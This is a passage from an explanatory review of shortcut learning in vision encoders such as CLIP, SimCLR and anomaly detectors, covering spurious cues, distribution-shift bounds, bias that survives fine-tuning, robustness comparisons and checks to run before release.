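| Trucks | 85.0 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 81.2 |
| Trucks, all with logo | 80.5 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 81.2 |

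Removing five maps eliminated almost all of the loss without reducing ordinary accuracy. Removing 20 made the encoder equally insensitive to the logo but lowered accuracy by about four points on both sets. Kauffmann and colleagues tested the repair only on trucks, not on PubMedCLIP or the fish. It may also harm tasks that depend on reading, such as recognising shop signs, which they did not test either.

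They argue for repairing encoders because downstream classifiers have to be corrected again for each new task. A repaired encoder helps with all of these tasks, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

### Defects missed after an improvement in image quality

Unsupervised systems can also fail when the data gets better. Factories use anomaly detectors that learn only from pictures of defect-free products and flag anything that looks too different from them. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector, D2Neighbors, which measures the pixel-by-pixel distance from a new picture to its nearest neighbours among the defect-free ones. They kept the five product types on which it did well, including pills and toothbrushes.

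The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), with an added step that separates coarse patterns from fine ones, and found that part of each anomaly score came from fine background noise. When they replaced the crude method for shrinking images with a smoother one that removes such noise, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

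Less noise can cause a defect to be missed. Suppose noise adds 3 to every score, a defect adds 2, and the alarm threshold is 4. A defective pill scores 5 and triggers the alarm. Without the noise, it scores 2 and passes.

PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that uses features from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring all pictures before training and use fixed both detectors, and D2Neighbors then scored 0.93 and PatchCore 0.96. Blurring removes the fine detail the detectors had relied on, so it would be the wrong choice for a product whose defects are hairline cracks.

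### A bound for data that has shifted

Arora and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the downstream classes look the same as they did in pretraining, so it does not cover cases like these. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (Alvandi and Rezaei, 2025) extends it to classes whose average embedding has moved. Let μ_c be the average embedding of class c in the pretraining data and μ′_c its average in the downstream data. Assume that no class's average moves by more than ε and that no embedding is longer than R.

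The average margin in that guarantee is f(x)·(μ₊ − μ₋). Moving each mean by at most ε changes this margin by at most 2Rε. If the loss curve is never steeper than Λ, the loss changes by at most 2ΛRε. Adding this to the earlier guarantee gives

L′_sup ≤ (L − τ)/(1 − τ) + 2ΛRε

where L′_sup is the classification loss with the shifted means, L the contrastive loss and τ the collision probability. The paper prints a minus sign before the last term, which would mean that a shift improves the guarantee. Its own discussion treats the term as a penalty that grows in proportion to ε, and the argument above requires a plus.

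In the earlier example, with ten classes and a contrastive loss of 0.55, the guaranteed loss was 0.5. With embeddings of length 1 and logarithms to base 2, Λ is 1.44, so a shift of 0.1 raises the guaranteed loss to 0.79. At a shift of about 0.17, it reaches 1. A classifier that gives every class the same score also has a loss of 1, so the guarantee is no longer useful. For classes absent from pretraining, Alvandi and Rezaei add a penalty for the distance between the new class mean and the nearest weighted average of the old ones.

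The proof allows the class means to change but assumes that the inputs still come from the pretraining data. When a hospital replaces its scanner, the scans used as inputs also change, so the bound accounts for only part of the change.

Alvandi and Rezaei tested the idea on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They pretrained a ResNet-34 contrastively on the clean images and used the clean class means to classify the corrupted ones. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the average distance between clean and corrupted means grew. They found the same trend with a SimCLR encoder when they treated its pretraining data as unknown and used clusters in place of the original classes.

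These experiments do not test the bound directly, since they use old means with new inputs, while the theorem uses new means with old inputs. They are also correlational, because severe noise both moves the means and destroys detail, and either could lower accuracy. On PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, accuracy on two-class tasks fell as the measured shift grew, from 81.5% for photographs to 66.4% for sketches. This pattern did not hold with all seven classes, where a linear classifier scored 50.0% on cartoons, which had the second-largest shift, and 31.3% on photographs, which had the smallest.

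### Does fine-tuning remove a fault?

Fine-tuning can leave an encoder's faults in place when the new data never triggers them. Suppose pretraining has left a classifier with a weight of 2 on the presence of a yellow square, and no picture in the fine-tuning data contains one. The gradient for each weight is the prediction error multiplied by the input, and this input is always zero. The weight therefore stays at 2 however long training lasts, and the classifier adds 2 to the score of any later picture that contains a yellow square.

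In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested this argument on deep networks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, pretrained a ResNet-18 with labels and adapted it to other datasets without squares. They counted how many correctly classified pictures the network got wrong once they added a square. The planted fault carried over to all the datasets. It was stronger with a frozen encoder than after fine-tuning, and it did not depend on how many pretraining pictures contained the square.

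When Salman and colleagues scattered squares at random over the new training pictures, fine-tuning the whole network removed the fault, but training only a new final layer on a frozen encoder left part of it. A new final layer can exclude a feature only if the encoder represents it separately from the features the task needs.

Natural faults also survived fine-tuning. One network was pretrained on pictures in which dogs, but never cats, appeared with people, and it remained sensitive to people after fine-tuning on pictures without people. An ordinary ImageNet network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 responded to a yellow circle, a cue for ImageNet's "tennis ball" class, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, did not. All these networks learned from labels, so the results are indirect evidence about contrastive encoders, but the argument about gradients applies regardless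 of how the starting weights were obtained.

A year later, *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reached the more hopeful conclusion that changing the fine-tuning data can reduce inherited bias. It confirmed that fine-tuned models inherit biases, especially when there are few fine-tuning examples and the misleading cue is conspicuous. But changing the strength of the misleading correlation in the fine-tuning data from 20% to 30% cut the bias on CelebA almost in half, without reducing performance.

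Fine-tuning can also damage a sound encoder. Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that the new final layer starts out untrained, so the encoder's weights change while that layer is still learning. This distorts the encoder's features and lowers accuracy on data unlike the fine-tuning set. On such data, average accuracy was 59.3% with full fine-tuning, 66.2% with a linear probe on the frozen encoder, and 68.9% with a two-step method. The two-step method trains the final layer first and then fine-tunes everything, so the encoder needs to change less. Full fine-tuning beat the linear probe only on the two test sets that closely resembled the training data.

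### Which shifts pretraining can help with

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, offer a rule for when the starting weights matter. For a linear classifier, they proved that fine-tuning ends at

final weights = w* + (the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the fine-tuning data)

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. Pretraining therefore affects predictions only for inputs that vary in ways the fine-tuning data did not. This is the same mechanism that preserved the yellow square, but it can preserve useful knowledge as well, such as how objects look at night.

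Pretraining can help a classifier handle conditions missing from its fine-tuning data, but it does not correct biases in that data. If the classifier has seen cats and dogs only by day during fine-tuning, pretraining can help it at night. If 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, pretraining does not help, because the data already covers every combination of animal and background and rewards the classifier for using the background.

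Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how much better pretrained models did on shifted pictures than models trained from scratch with the same accuracy on unshifted pictures. Pretraining gave almost no benefit when they tinted ImageNet pictures by class and broke that link in the test set, but it helped substantially when the test pictures had a new tint or were upside down. None of the 55 pretrained models they fine-tuned on ImageNet gained more than 1.8 points on ImageNet-V2, a new test set that closely resembles the original, although some gained a great deal on sketches. The two-step method from Kumar and colleagues, which protects good features, gave no advantage on the biased data either, so it does not correct bad associations.

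By this rule, fine-tuning CLIP on the truck pictures would probably not stop it from using the logo, because the logo does indicate garbage trucks in the training set. Fine-tuning on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label should help. To predict hair colour in CelebA, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photographs of women and made a copy of each with only the hair colour changed. A CLIP model fine-tuned on these 64 pictures was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, and still accurate. Training from scratch on such pairs also gave a robust model, but it needed many more pairs to approach the same accuracy.

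On satellite images, researchers combined pretraining with a method that retrains the final layer on equal numbers of images from each region. Pretraining and retraining corrected mostly different mistakes, and together they corrected most of both sets.

### Where contrastive encoders are more robust

Contrastive encoders are not generally more fragile than networks trained with labels. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) compared published ResNet-50 encoders on five picture collections, using nearest neighbours for classification. The study corrupted the pictures by changing their brightness or shuffling parts of each one. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each encoder lost, averaged over six corruptions. Where the study tested two versions, the table includes both.

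| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | Car models | All five collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 31.5%, 32.1% | 51.2%, 53.2% | 39.8%, 40.7% |
| SimCLR v2 | 31.5% | 43.0% | 36.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 28.1%, 31.3% | 36.8%, 39.7% | 32.8%, 35.7% |
| BYOL | 29.3% | 42.9% | 35.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 26.7% | 43.0% | 34.7% |

The advantage held after full fine-tuning, and contrastive vision transformers showed it too. It was largest on car models and small or absent on CIFAR-10 for SimCLR. The study suggests that training with labels squeezes each class's embeddings together and discards variation that would help with damaged pictures. Adding a term that spreads the embeddings out raised a supervised network's accuracy on shuffled pictures from 39.7% to 44.3%, without lowering it on intact ones.

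When the researchers corrupted the pretraining pictures instead, the order reversed. On 100 ImageNet classes, MoCo v2 lost an average of 28.0% of its accuracy over eight corruptions, and the supervised network lost 11.0%. The paper prints the supervised average as 6.65%, which does not match its eight individual results. Much of MoCo v2's loss came from cropping pictures after they were shuffled, because a crop of a shuffled picture no longer has the same arrangement as the whole. Cropping before shuffling cut the loss for one kind of shuffling from 27.8% to 5.4%.

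Unequal class sizes, however, hurt MoCo v2 less than they hurt supervised training. MoCo v2's accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 pretraining images was 31.0%, about the same as with balanced data (30.6%). This is further evidence that full minority collapse is unlikely in ordinary pretraining. The supervised network was still more accurate on these classes, at 41.0%.

These findings are compatible with the failures on trucks and X-rays. Shuffling a picture damages useful and misleading cues alike, so it measures how much damage an encoder can tolerate. Pasting a logo on every truck leaves the truck intact and shows which cues the classifier was using. Because the two tests measure different things, an encoder can do well on one and badly on the other.

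### Is the method or the data to blame?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning come less from the data than from the learning method. Their main evidence is that different encoders relied on different cues in the same pictures. They attribute SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' reliance on people in the pictures to cropping, because a person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops and is enough to match them. They point out that text and faces often help CLIP match a picture with its caption.

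CLIP differs from the other models in both its training data and its loss, so comparing it with them cannot separate the effects of the two. Comparing SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the supervised network is better, because all three were probably trained on ImageNet. However, the researchers did not test their explanation by retraining an encoder without cropping.

Other researchers changed the data and kept the method fixed. Stojnić and colleagues made CLIP-type encoders more or less sensitive to which camera took a photograph by choosing which captioned photographs to train on. Tonmoy restored emotion recognition in an audio encoder by rewriting captions. Salman and colleagues created a fault by editing some dog pictures. These experiments give stronger evidence of cause than comparing finished encoders does, though Salman and colleagues used labels and an artificial cue.

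*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that the pretraining collection should include the kind of picture the classifier will later be tested on. The researchers trained classifiers on labelled pictures of one kind and tested them on another, across eight benchmarks. Accuracy averaged 48.9% without pretraining and 62.4% with pretraining on unlabelled pictures of both kinds. Adding self-training, in which the classifier learns from its own guesses on the new kind of picture, raised accuracy to 67.6%. When the researchers left the new kind out of pretraining, the combined method's accuracy fell to about the level of pretraining alone.

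In a simplified theoretical model with unlimited unlabelled data, contrastive pretraining strengthens the useful feature relative to the misleading one, but the embeddings remain correlated with the misleading feature. The distortions in the model affect all features alike, so training provides no basis for discarding the misleading one, even with more data of the same kind.

The two explanations are largely compatible. The fault requires both a cue in the data and a training task that rewards the encoder for using it, so removing either should prevent the fault. Captions play a part in both explanations, because they are part of the collected data and also define what counts as a match. To measure how much each factor contributes, researchers would have to train several methods on several versions of one collection and run the same shortcut tests on every encoder.

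### Checks before release

Different checks catch different faults, and a high average score on a test set from the usual source catches none of those above.

| Check | What it requires | What it revealed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each data source separately | Records of where items came from | False alarms on GitHub X-rays | Faults common to all sources |
| Explain similar pairs with BiLRP | Someone to inspect the pairs | Reliance on text, logos and people | Faint traces spread over a whole picture |
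| Add a suspected cue to every test picture | A suspicion about the cue | CLIP's use of logos | Cues that nobody suspects |
| Change an ordinary processing step | The original files | Defects missed after resizing | Changes that nobody tries |

Scoring by source takes the least work of these checks, and it would have been enough to reject the COVID-19 classifier. It needs enough cases from each source, though, and 25 negative scans are too few to distinguish a poor classifier from a very poor one. If the source records are missing, BiLRP can suggest which cue to look for, and adding or removing that cue can then confirm whether the classifier relies on it. Counting how often the classifier gives each wrong answer also helps, since a single cue tends to push errors towards the same few classes.

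For faint traces such as JPEG settings, Ramos and colleagues' comparison of favourable and unfavourable arrangements is the better test. Alvandi and Rezaei's distance between class means could serve as a warning that new data differs from old, but calculating it for known classes requires labelled examples of the new data, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly.

An encoder's developer can run some of these checks before release, but cannot know which cues will correlate with which answers in someone else's data. People who build on the encoder therefore also have to test the finished system, including with cues that never appear in their own training images, such as the yellow circle whose effect persisted after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.
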